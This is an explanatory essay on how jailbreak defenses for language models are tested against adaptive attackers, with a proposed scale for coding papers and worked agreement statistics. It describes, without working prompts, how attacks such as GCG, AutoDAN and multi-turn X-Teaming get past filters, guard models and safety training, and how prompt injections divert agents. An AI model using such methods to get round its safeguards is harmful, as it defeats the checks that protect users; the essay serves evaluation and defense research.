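# Adaptive-attack testing in Chinese and Western jailbreak defense papers

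## What it means to test a defense against an attacker who knows it

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what its rules forbid, and a jailbreak defense is any measure against such inputs. Research groups in mainland China and in the West have both published jailbreak defenses, usually with a test in the same paper. To test a defense, researchers can collect known attack prompts beforehand, called a fixed attack set, and run them unchanged against the defended model. Or they can study how the defense works and alter the attack until it gets around the defense. A defense that stops nearly every attack in a fixed set may stop very few once the attacker has studied it, so a comparison of Chinese and Western defenses means little without knowing which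 test the researchers ran on each.

### Jailbreaks, defenses and the attack success rate

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft, describes a jailbreak as a series of steps. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a new prompt, T(P). The model M answers with R = M(T(P)). A judge, which in practice is often another program, then returns "true" if R fulfils the malicious intent of P. The judge assesses R against P, never T(P), because the transformation can change the wording so much that the intent is no longer clear.

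The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a forbidden answer. Xu and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on this number, because a high ASR may not reproduce on a second run, and two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses. An ASR also measures only one attack against one defense, so a low rate for one attack doesn't show that the defense will stop another.

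The same survey sorts defenses by the stage at which they act. Input filters screen the user's message before the model receives it, using hand-written rules or a separate classifier. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives as examples trained guard models such as WildGuard and filters that measure perplexity (roughly, how improbable a text is under a language model), which is high for garbled strings. System-prompt defenses add safety instructions to the text the operator places before each conversation, without changing the model itself.

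Fine-tuning defenses change the model's parameters. Developers train the model further on curated safety data to make it more likely to refuse, and they have to repeat the work for each new model. Other defenses intervene during generation, for instance by steering the choice of the next word toward safe continuations or by monitoring the model's internal state. Output filters check the finished response and block or rewrite it; Llama Guard is a common choice. These categories overlap, since WildGuard, for example, can check either prompts or responses. *SoK* (2025), a separate survey with the same short title, instead divides defenses into methods that detect an attack and methods that alter the input, the model or the output.

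Replaying old prompts is a poor test because each kind of defense puts a different obstacle in the attacker's way. For example, if a perplexity filter guards a model and the fixed attack set consists of garbled strings that worked on the unfiltered model, the filter will catch most of them. But an attacker who knows about the filter would search only among fluent sentences, and the result on garbled strings doesn't show whether that search would succeed.

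A generic optimization attack falls between a replay and a tailored attack. Testers run a published attack algorithm against the defended system without modifying the algorithm to counter the defense. The algorithm receives feedback from the system, which makes it a harder test than a replay, but its search doesn't account for how the defense works. A tailored, or defense-aware, attack is one altered to counter the particular defense, and this is the strict sense of "adaptive attack". The looser sense includes any attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, as many generic algorithms do. A paper that uses the term may mean either.

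### The attacker knows the system

The reason for assuming that the attacker knows the defense comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One of them was that a cipher system must not depend on being secret, so that no harm is done if the enemy captures it. Only the key, which the users can change, should have to stay secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

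*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. According to the paper, a defender may keep a small piece of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By the same reasoning, the wording of a system prompt is a poor secret for a defense to depend on if users can get the model to repeat it.

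A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send queries, but either may know how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues hold that nobody can reasonably expect the method to stay secret, even in the black-box case. One can object that this is too generous to someone attacking a commercial chatbot, who sees little besides the inputs and outputs and may not know which filters stand in between. For a defense in a published paper, though, the point is hard to dispute, since the paper describes the method to anyone who reads it.

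An attacker who knows the defense must still stay within the threat model, which states what attackers know, what they can access and what resources they can use. Xu and colleagues, for instance, exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model, so a fine-tuning attack would not refute a defense tested under their threat model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and restricted only by the threat model. If researchers then repair their defense, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and they need to test against a new one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

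Carlini and colleagues argue that a strong published attack is not enough to test a new defense, because the attack's inventors tuned it against the defenses that existed at the time. Against a new defense, it may work badly or fail outright because of problems that an informed attacker could quickly fix. They consider a test against attackers unaware of the defense a bare minimum that provides very limited evidence of robustness.

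### Counting successes request by request

Even with good attacks, the way of adding up the results matters. Most testers run several attacks, and the obvious summary is to work out the ASR of each and report the highest. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking, for each input, the attack that works best on that input, and averaging only then. In symbols, let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on request x and 0 if it fails. The two summaries are:

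- highest single attack: max over a of [ mean over x of s(a, x) ]
- per-input worst case: mean over x of [ max over a of s(a, x) ]

The original work counts image classifiers' correct answers under attack, so its formula has a minimum where this one has a maximum. The per-input figure is never lower than the success rate of the strongest single attack. It also reflects the position of a real attacker, who has one request in mind and can try one method after another.

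In an invented example, three fixed attacks succeed on 8, 10 and 12 of the same 100 harmful requests. Together, they succeed on 25 different requests, while a defense-aware attack succeeds on 60.

| Summary (all numbers invented) | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the three fixed attacks | 10% |
| Highest single fixed attack | 12% |
| Per-input worst case, three fixed attacks | 25% |
| Defense-aware attack alone | 60% |
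| Per-input worst case, all four attacks | between 60% and 85% |

The per-input figure of 25 depends on how much the fixed attacks overlap. It would be 12 if they had all succeeded on the same requests and 30 if they had not overlapped at all. The per-input measure therefore corrects an understatement that is largest when the attacks differ most from each other, but it cannot account for an attack that was not run. The increase from 25 to 60 comes entirely from the attacker's knowledge of the defense, and no way of summing the first three rows would have revealed it.

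Judging errors can also inflate this measure, and they matter more for jailbreaks than for images. The correct label of an image is known, but a jailbreak test relies on a judge that makes mistakes, and taking the best of many attempts counts those mistakes as successes. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, then 20 independent attempts per request would make a perfect defense appear to fail on about 18% of requests (1 − 0.99²⁰). A high worst-case figure from many attempts therefore needs a check on the judge.

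### What happened with image classifiers

The case for defense-aware testing rests mostly on earlier research into adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person would not notice, but that a classifier labels wrongly. Researchers proposed a growing number of defenses against them in the 2010s and reported accuracy under attack, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly, so a low number means that the attack succeeded.

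Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the three researchers call obfuscated gradients. Standard attacks follow the gradient, a calculation of which small change to each pixel will raise the classifier's error most. If a defense inserts a step with no usable gradient, or adds randomness, these attacks fail to find the pictures that would fool the classifier, even though such pictures still exist. The researchers built attacks for each case and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures, held up as well as their papers had claimed.

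One of the six defenses, for example, randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. The paper that proposed it tested an attacker who knew this and optimized the attack over a small set of fixed resizing patterns. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. The paper dismissed a stronger attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at each step, averaged the gradient over them, and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

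*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of defenses evaluated against adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers then examined thirteen recent defenses from the main machine-learning conferences and circumvented every one. The abstract slightly overstates how many of these defenses had already been through attempted adaptive evaluations. It says all thirteen, but the introduction says "almost all", and the chapters on three of the defenses note that the original papers contain no adaptive analysis, or no explicit one. The researchers chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for the literature, but they did not choose them by outcome. The original teams confirmed the results for twelve of the thirteen defenses.

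The original tests often failed for mundane reasons, such as stopping an attack too early. For one defense that combined several classifiers, the reported accuracy of about 48% came from attacks that ran for only ten steps. Lowering that figure required no new ideas. Tripling the step size alone cut it to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps reduced it to 10%, three repetitions reduced it to 7%, and using a different published attack on the remaining pictures eventually reduced it to zero.

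Other failures lay in the design of the adaptive attack itself. ME-Net, which proposes a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, introduces two adaptive attacks, but both did worse than an existing technique it also tried. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged that existing technique over the defense's randomness, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. They also examined a set of detectors meant to reject altered pictures, and at first thought the original evaluation had done everything right. But its attack raised the scores of all the wrong detectors when it needed to fool only one, which wasted the small changes the rules allowed. Correcting this goal took one version of the defense from 30% to 11% and another from 55% to 37%. The last result is a partial break, since the defense kept some robustness.

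Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defense. They compared their results with those of AutoAttack, an automated battery of attacks, on four defenses that both had tested. Their hand-designed attacks completely broke two defenses that AutoAttack only partly broke. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for image classifiers. A shared battery is useful because it makes results comparable and prevents mistakes such as running an attack for only ten steps, but it isn't tailored to the defense being tested.

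Anyone counting adaptive tests in the jailbreak literature has to decide separately whether each paper ran a defense-aware attack and whether that attack was any good. Even the first question is not clear-cut. Tramèr and colleagues cite the 2018 study for their figure of one third, but that study reports that all nine of its defenses were presented as robust to adaptive, white-box attacks. The lower figure presumably reflects a stricter definition of an adaptive test. A count of jailbreak papers will also depend on the definition, so a four-level scale works better than a yes or no.

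The quality of an attack is harder to judge from a paper, though there are warning signs. An adaptive attack probably misses the defense's weak point if it does no better than a generic attack, or if it doesn't succeed more often when the attacker gets more freedom or more steps. Often the only firm evidence is a later attack by people who did not build the defense, and for many defenses no one has published one.

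The success rates a paper reports for its own defense are a poor substitute for evidence from an attacker who knows the defense. One of the two defenses that survived in 2018 had claimed only 16% accuracy at the attack strength chosen in its own paper, which Athalye and colleagues attribute to a strong attack, correctly run. Another defense had reported accuracy above 60%, on a different set of pictures, and its accuracy fell to zero. Ranking Chinese and Western groups by the ASRs in their own papers would likewise favor the group with the gentler tests.

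## Existing counts of adaptive testing

The fullest count of adaptive testing covers backdoor defenses, not jailbreak defenses. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training, for instance by tampering with the training data. It appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Several research groups have claimed that adaptive testing is rare for language models, but they support this with examples instead of a percentage.

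### The count for backdoor defenses

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Line of Defense*, searched nine leading conferences for papers on backdoor defenses published from 2018 to 2025 and found 181. Four of the conferences cover security (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five cover AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They added two defenses from elsewhere, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because other papers often use them for comparison. The figures for 2025 are incomplete.

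Abad and colleagues read all 183 papers and recorded details of each by hand in a .csv file, including the conference, the year, the datasets, the attacks, whether the paper tested an adaptive attacker, and what it assumed the attacker knew about the defense. They describe the file as public and invite others to add to it, although they say in a footnote that they will release their code and additional results only after their own paper is accepted.

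They report that about 58% of the defenses consider an adaptive attacker. The table below combines their percentages with their count of papers per conference, and the last column multiplies the two.

| Conferences | Papers | Share considering an adaptive attacker | Implied number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI conferences | 133 | about 55% | about 73 |
| Four security conferences | 48 | about 67% | about 32 |
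| All, including the two added papers | 183 | about 58% | about 106 |

The gap of 12 percentage points between the two types of conference amounts to only about six of the 48 security papers. It could still distort a comparison between countries, because research groups publish in different places. Suppose one country's groups sent 90% of their papers to AI conferences and another's sent half. If both tested at the same rates for each type of conference, as given in the table, the first country would show 56% and the second 61%.

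The 58% figure covers backdoor defenses and is not an estimate for jailbreak defenses. Most of the 183 papers deal with image models, and a backdoor attacker interferes with training, while a jailbreak attacker only writes inputs. Abad and colleagues also point out that many more backdoor defenses exist outside the nine conferences.

### How 58% can also be "almost never"

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that defenses are "almost never tested" against adaptive attackers who are aware of the defense, and later that only a few papers consider advanced triggers such as adaptive ones. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 58% figure, and the paper's method section gives no rule for what counts as an adaptive attacker.

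The statements would agree if "consider" meant something weaker than "test". A paper can discuss an adaptive attacker in a paragraph on limitations without running the attack, and if most of the 106 papers did only that, actual tests would be rare. But the researchers describe the entry in their file as whether a paper tested an adaptive attacker, so this explanation requires that they also counted papers that only discussed one.

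A looser meaning of "adaptive" could also explain the difference. Some published backdoor attacks have the word in their names, such as Adap-Blend, which is hard to detect because it leaves little trace in a model's internal features. But when a defense is tested with Adap-Blend, nobody alters the attack for that defense. Abad and colleagues seem to use the word in this looser sense. They mention re-evaluating defenses against "adaptive, stealthy attacks", yet their experimental setup lists five published attacks and none built for a particular defense. If so, 58% of papers could include an "adaptive" attack while almost none included a defense-aware one. However, this reading does not fit their remark that only a few papers consider adaptive triggers.

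The introduction may overstate the problem, or the researchers may have discounted tests they thought too weak to count. The 58% is better evidence because it comes from reading the papers one by one, but it shows only that most of them dealt with an adaptive attacker in some form. Anyone could settle the question by checking what each attacker knew in the papers marked as adaptive, which Abad and colleagues recorded separately in the file.

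### Claims about language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made the broadest claim about language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote that most defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model processes for a user, such as an email, to divert the model from the user's task.

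Nasr and colleagues cite eight works for relying on fixed attack sets and three for running generic optimization attacks. One work is in both lists, so there are ten in all, and they give no percentage. The ten examples show that some developers, including large ones such as Meta's Llama team and xAI, test defenses without adaptive attacks, but they cannot show that most do. A researcher could have compiled the same list whether 30% or 90% of defenses lacked an adaptive test.

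Nasr and colleagues also want attacks to be "strong", meaning both defense-aware and backed by considerable resources. A paper that ran a tailored attack on a small budget would not meet this standard, but it would still count in a survey of whether papers tested any adaptive attacker. The claim by Nasr and colleagues could therefore be correct even if the share of jailbreak papers with some adaptive test were as high as the 58% for backdoors.

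Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses, chosen to cover a range of techniques. One was DataSentinel, which detects prompt injections. They note that in its original paper, the detector missed almost no attacks when tested against a generic optimization attack and "heuristic adaptive attacks". At least one of the 12 had therefore already undergone what its developers called adaptive testing. Only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly jailbreak defenses, so the selection is weak evidence about jailbreak papers in particular.

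Nasr and colleagues also call the state of adaptive testing for language models strictly worse than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade ago. If they mean that defenses are tested adaptively less often, this is hard to reconcile with earlier work by two of them. Carlini and Tramèr were among the researchers who put the share of adaptively tested image defenses at close to zero in 2017, so the share for language model defenses could not be much lower.

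The comparison makes more sense as a criticism of the available attacks. Algorithms that needed little computation reliably broke defenses for image models, but Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on language models as slow, computationally demanding and often worse than a skilled person. Their example is GCG, a widely used algorithm that searches for a string of text to add to a request. GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a string of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They think the amount of computation is one reason researchers rely on fixed datasets and short runs of generic attacks.

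Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about a narrower field in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. They write that tests of detection methods have largely ignored adaptive attacks, citing three such methods, and later that multiple defenses neglect adaptive attacks, citing four. Attention Tracker is cited both times, so they cite six works as evidence.

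Jia and colleagues cite 16 works when they sort existing defenses into types, which gives a rough denominator for the six defenses they name as lacking adaptive tests. All six are among the 16, but the paper does not state whether the other ten included adaptive tests, so six out of 16 is not a rate. The list of six may also be incomplete. Jia and colleagues say that StruQ and SecAlign were both originally tested against hand-written and optimized attacks, yet they name only SecAlign as lacking an adaptive test.

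Their own experiments included one strong and one weak adaptive attack. They altered two existing attacks to counter SecAlign and scored each from 0 to 1 by how well the model carried out the attacker's task. On one benchmark, the adaptive version of GCG raised the score from 0.24 to 0.46. The adaptive version of a hand-written attack scored slightly lower than the original (0.04 versus 0.06), possibly because the changes made it about twice as long. If SecAlign's developers had run only the second attack, a survey would have counted it as an adaptive test even though it was weaker than the original attack.

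In Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) call adaptive evaluation crucial because many defenses that did well on their fixed test set failed after small changes to the attack. This is evidence of what happens when testers adapt their attacks, not of how often other researchers do so. It is also not fully independent of *The Attacker Moves Second*, since seven of that paper's 14 authors also worked on the Gemini paper.

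### What the jailbreak surveys record

Surveys of jailbreak defenses would be the natural place for a count, because they already sort the papers into tables. A May 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues from Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists 20 defenses in a table. Its columns record the year, whether code is available, what access to the model the defense needs, whether it works on other models, whether it requires an extra model or fine-tuning, and what resources it needs to run. No column records how the original researchers tested the defense.

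A second table in the same survey compares 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. It has no column on adaptive testing either. It does support Xu and colleagues' report that 20 of the 28 evaluate attacks by ASR alone, but that count doesn't show whether the attacker knew about the defense.

The largest of the tables is in Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Renmin University. A guardrail is a defense that monitors a model's inputs, outputs or internal state without retraining the model. The table classifies its 45 entries by six properties, none of which is adaptive testing. One property, whether a guardrail is static or dynamic, could be mistaken for it because the paper glosses "dynamic" as "adaptive" in one place. The label refers to whether the guardrail alters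 suspicious inputs, not to how it was attacked.

For their own experiments, Wang and colleagues use "adaptive" in the broad sense that includes generic algorithms. They ran nine attacks against a set of guardrails:

- Three used fixed prompts, identical for every model and guardrail.
- Three used prompts made for the particular language model, but every guardrail protecting that model received the same ones.
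- Three, called TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, produced different prompts for each guardrail. Wang and colleagues call these adaptive.

All three in the last group count here as generic optimization attacks. The second group, which includes GCG, is easy to misclassify. If researchers optimized GCG prompts against the bare model and then passed them to the guardrail, they tested the guardrail only on replayed prompts, even though a paper that reports running GCG may seem to have tested its defense against an optimizing attacker.

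The results also show that attacks labeled "adaptive" can differ widely in strength, which a survey would miss if it treated them as equivalent. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step before it judges a prompt, had the lowest average ASR in the main experiment, at 13.5%. Two of the adaptive attacks, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer, succeeded against it on 3% and 1% of requests, but the third, X-Teaming, succeeded on 92%. X-Teaming spreads its attack over several turns of conversation, which may explain more of its success than its use of feedback does.

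The most recent of the three surveys has the widest search. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Florida International University, searched six databases and the main conferences for work from 2022 to 2026, followed citations in both directions, and last updated the search in August 2026. They kept 63 distinct defenses from 88 candidate studies or methods, and 116 distinct attacks from 271 candidates.

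Mia and colleagues coded the works they included for several features, including "evaluation characteristics". That category could cover adaptive testing, but they do not specify what it includes in their description of the method. They group defenses by the part of an AI system that each one protects. They warn that adaptive attacks may defeat input filters and fixed detectors, but do not report how many papers tested for this.

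They also tested 16 defenses against nine published attacks, using 50 harmful requests. One of the defenses, ICD, shows the model examples of safe behavior before it answers. The GCG attack never succeeded against ICD, but the AutoDAN attack succeeded on 66% of requests. A paper that did no adaptive testing could therefore report a perfect result or a poor one for the same defense, depending on which published attack it used.

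None of these surveys lists the authors' country or institution among the features it codes, and no published count comparing Chinese and Western practice has turned up. The quickest way to produce one would be to add affiliations to the file of 183 backdoor papers. That count would cover only backdoor defenses at nine conferences, and it is still uncertain what the 58% measures. A count for jailbreak defenses would require coding the papers from scratch.

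## How to decide whether a paper ran an adaptive test

A figure such as the 58% from Abad and colleagues is hard to interpret without a stated rule for what counts as adaptive. The rule must be clear enough for two people to read the same paper and reach the same answer. The codes in the following sections use a scale from 0 to 3. It builds on the distinctions that Nasr and colleagues draw between fixed, generic and defense-aware attacks, but it isn't an established standard.

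| Level | Strongest test of the paper's main defense |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed attack set only |
| 1 | Generic optimization attack on the defended system |
| 2 | Defense-aware attack |
| 3 | Defense-aware testing with several methods and a large budget, or by informed outside attackers |

### Four questions

To find the level, a coder asks four questions in order:

1. Did the testers collect or generate all the attack prompts before they applied the defense? If so, the paper is at level 0.
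2. Did they run the attack against the whole defended system, so that it could respond to the defense? If not, the paper stays at level 0. If so, it reaches level 1.
3. Did they change the attack because of the defense? If so, it reaches level 2.
4. Did they run several such attacks with a large budget, or did outsiders who knew about the defense attack it? Either is enough for level 3.

A replay earns only level 0 because prompts that worked on one system often fail on another. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured this for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using outside material such as documents. They saved 62 successful attacks on three models and replayed each attack three times against each model. The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of replays against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two. Old prompts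 may likewise fail against a new defense even if the defense is weak.

If a defense has several parts, the attack has to run against all of them together. Suppose a developer filters both the input and the output but runs the search with only the input filter on. The search never tries its prompts against the output filter, so testing the finished prompts on the whole system is still a replay.

Whether a test is level 1 or level 2 depends on why the testers changed the attack. Adding a penalty for text that the developers' own filter would flag makes an attack defense-aware, while running a standard algorithm for more steps does not. A deliberate choice between published attacks is harder to classify. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the AutoDAN attacks can get past perplexity filters because they generate natural-looking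 text. If the developers of a perplexity filter choose AutoDAN for this reason, they have considered their defense's weakness but have not altered the attack, so the test stays at level 1. Someone could reasonably prefer level 2, because a well-chosen standard attack may be more effective than a poorly designed tailored one.

Level 3 has the least exact boundary because researchers state budgets in different units, such as queries, steps, hours of computing or numbers of people, and none of these units has a set threshold for a large budget. As a reference point, Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should not count as computationally secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours. A tailored attack that ran for a few minutes on one GPU would fall well short of that.

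A defense can reach a high level and still be weak, since most of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke would probably have reached level 2.

### What to record about each paper

Besides the level, the coder records:

- what the attacker knew about the defense and what access the attacker had to the model
- the budget, in whatever unit the researchers used
- the ASR with and without adaptation, if the researchers report both
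- the passage on which the code rests

The attacker's knowledge of the defense and access to the model need separate entries, because even a black-box attacker may know how the defense works. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access: to the whole model, to its output with the probabilities, and to its output only.

Comparing the success rates of the unchanged and adapted attacks shows whether the adaptation helped. In one experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 attempts against a model that started afresh each round, and in 17 of 54 against a model that remembered earlier rounds. When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to take account of the memory, the attack succeeded in only 8 of 54 attempts. If the memory were a published defense, its developers would be rated level 2 for running the rewritten attack. But a reader who saw only that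 result would think attacks succeed about half as often as the unchanged attack did.

Some papers are too vague to show whether a test was adaptive. For example, researchers may report a result for GCG without explaining whether they ran it against the undefended model or the defended one. In such cases, the coder gives the lower level and marks it as uncertain. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 72 papers on language models and security for nine common pitfalls, also used a separate label for papers too vague to judge.

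### Attacks that adapt to the model or to its replies

Many attacks called "adaptive" are adapted to something other than an added defense. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) adopt the strict definition from Tramèr and colleagues, but the defense they attack is mostly the model's own safety training. They customized their attacks for each model rather than for each request. Where a model revealed its word probabilities, they could add a random search of up to 10,000 steps, with up to 10 restarts. With GPT-4 as the judge, they report success on all 50 test requests for every leading model they tried, all from 2024 or earlier. They also note that GPT-4 wrongly judged several attacks on Claude 2.1 to be successful.

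These attacks are defense-aware if the model's training is the defense under test. For example, R2D2's developers trained the model to resist GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that R2D2 was very sensitive to one type of prompt, used that type in their attack, and reached a 100% success rate. Earlier work had reached 61%, on a different set of requests. If R2D2's developers had run such an attack themselves, their paper would be at level 2.

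The code may be different if developers put a new filter in front of Llama 2, another of the models, and test it with the 2024 attack. The code is level 0 if they replay the prompts that worked on the unfiltered model, level 1 if they run the search again with the filter in place, and level 2 if they rework the attack to counter the filter. In all three cases they could truthfully write that they had tested their filter against an adaptive attack.

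Jain and colleagues use "adaptive" to mean that the attacker learns from earlier replies. One language model has up to 15 rounds to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker sees its own earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defending model normally starts afresh each round. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they report attack success rates of 0% to 1% in the first round, depending on the defending model, and 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

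Extra attempts alone do not explain the increase. In a smaller experiment with the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers that could see the history won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers that could not see it won none of 36.

An attacker can learn from replies without knowing that a defense exists, so an attack that only does this is at level 1. Jain and colleagues also tested what amounts to a simple defense, a paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. The paragraph reduced successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. The attacker could learn from replies with or without the paragraph, but the main text doesn't describe any change to the attack to counter the defense. This test would also be at level 1, even though the paper has "adaptive" in its title.

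### Defenses with a mathematical guarantee

For some defenses, a proof replaces part of the testing. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, guards against attackers who add text to a harmful request. In its simplest form, it deletes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and passes the full prompt and every shortened version to a safety filter. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

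Suppose an attacker appends a string α to a request P. If α has no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is P itself. Therefore:

- if filter(P) = harmful and |α| ≤ d, then erase-and-check(P + α) = harmful

This holds for every string up to that length, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the defense. Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate the guaranteed detection rate without using attack prompts. It equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. With up to 20 deletions allowed, the system also classified 97% of safe prompts correctly.

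The guarantee does not cover longer additions or reworded requests. If the attacker rewords P, none of the shortened versions is the original request, so only an experiment can show whether the filter recognizes the new wording. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions a similar problem with images: Ghiasi and colleagues devised a "Shadow Attack" to break defenses that came with guarantees. If the proof behind a defense is correct, an attack can succeed only outside the proof's assumptions.

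The amount of computation the guarantee requires also matters for coding. The number of versions to check grows in proportion to d if the attacker adds text only at the end, but exponentially with d if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed three faster variants, which have no guarantee, and tested them on prompts generated by GCG.

A coder should record the guarantee and its limits separately and base the level on the experiments. A proof alone should not earn level 3, because the paper would then get credit for resisting reworded requests that nobody had tried. The faster variants have no proof, and a test with an unmodified generic algorithm such as GCG earns level 1 at most.

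### Tests that are missing, hidden or out of date

Researchers sometimes acknowledge that they did not run an adaptive test. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a framework for testing how easily an attacker can manipulate language models that grade other models' answers. They tested 15 attacks and eight defenses. In their limitations section, they write that they did not assume an attacker with full knowledge of the defense and that they leave defense-aware attacks to future work. This disclosure helps readers, but it earns no credit on the scale because nobody ran the attack.

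An earlier version of the same paper has no limitations section between the results and the conclusion, so a coder who read only that version could miss the admission. Results can also change between versions. In their July 2026 full text, Jain and colleagues report ASRs of 7.9% to 16.8% over 15 rounds, lower than in their conference abstract, although both texts describe 945 contests. A coder should use the latest public version and note its date.

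The coder also has to read the appendices. Jain and colleagues, for example, put the full results of their experiments on memory in an appendix. A coder who stopped at the conclusion could give a paper level 1 even though its appendix describes a tailored attack.

A tailored attack can also be out of date by the time the paper appears, so a paper reaches level 2 only if the developers adapted the attack again after their last change to the defense. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to evaluating a model on test data, which developers are supposed to keep separate from the data used to build it. If a paper leaves the order of events unclear, the coder marks the level as uncertain.

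### Why searching for "adaptive" gives the wrong count

Searching papers for the word "adaptive" would count some that ran no adaptive test and miss others that did. Li and colleagues, for example, use the word for the attacks they did not run. They also use "adaptive intervention" for something a defender does and "adaptive search" for an attack guided by scores from a commercial grading service. In these three cases, they did not alter any attack to counter a defense they knew about.

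The search would also miss tests that researchers describe in other words. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, the attack closest to a defense-aware one is the one they rewrote for a model with memory, and they call the attacker's instructions "tailored". Other researchers may write of an informed attacker or a white-box attack on the full system. A paper written in Chinese may describe such a test without using the English word at all.

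These errors may not cancel out. If groups in one country used "adaptive" for any attack that learns from replies, while groups in the other used it only for attacks tailored to the defense, a word search would show a difference in testing when only the vocabulary differed. The search can still help find passages that a person should read.

### How closely two coders agree

Even with written rules, two people will code some papers differently. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what chance alone would produce. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula:

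κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 24 papers and decide whether each one reached at least level 2. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
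|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| First coder: no | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 24 |

The coders agree on 20 of the 24 papers, so p_o is 0.83. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that Cohen found p_e by imagining that each coder gave the same numbers of yes and no answers as before, but at random. They would then both answer yes with probability 12/24 × 14/24 = 0.29 and both answer no with probability 12/24 × 10/24 = 0.21, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.67.

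Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on the convention. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of tumor cells, calls agreement of 0.6 or more substantial. *Antibody Response against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, a review of vaccine studies, uses a stricter scale on which agreement is strong only above 0.80.

Kappa also depends on how common the yes answers are. If the coders had agreed on 1 yes and 19 no, with the same four disputes, they would still have agreed on 20 papers. But agreement by chance would have risen to 0.78, and kappa would have fallen to 0.25. If adaptive tests are rare, a few disputes can make the coding look unreliable even when the coders agree on most papers.

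The review by Evertz and colleagues shows how much work careful coding takes. Fifteen researchers took part, using detailed guidelines they had first tried out on a few papers. Two reviewers read each paper without seeing each other's judgments, then resolved their differences one-to-one or, where needed, in a group.

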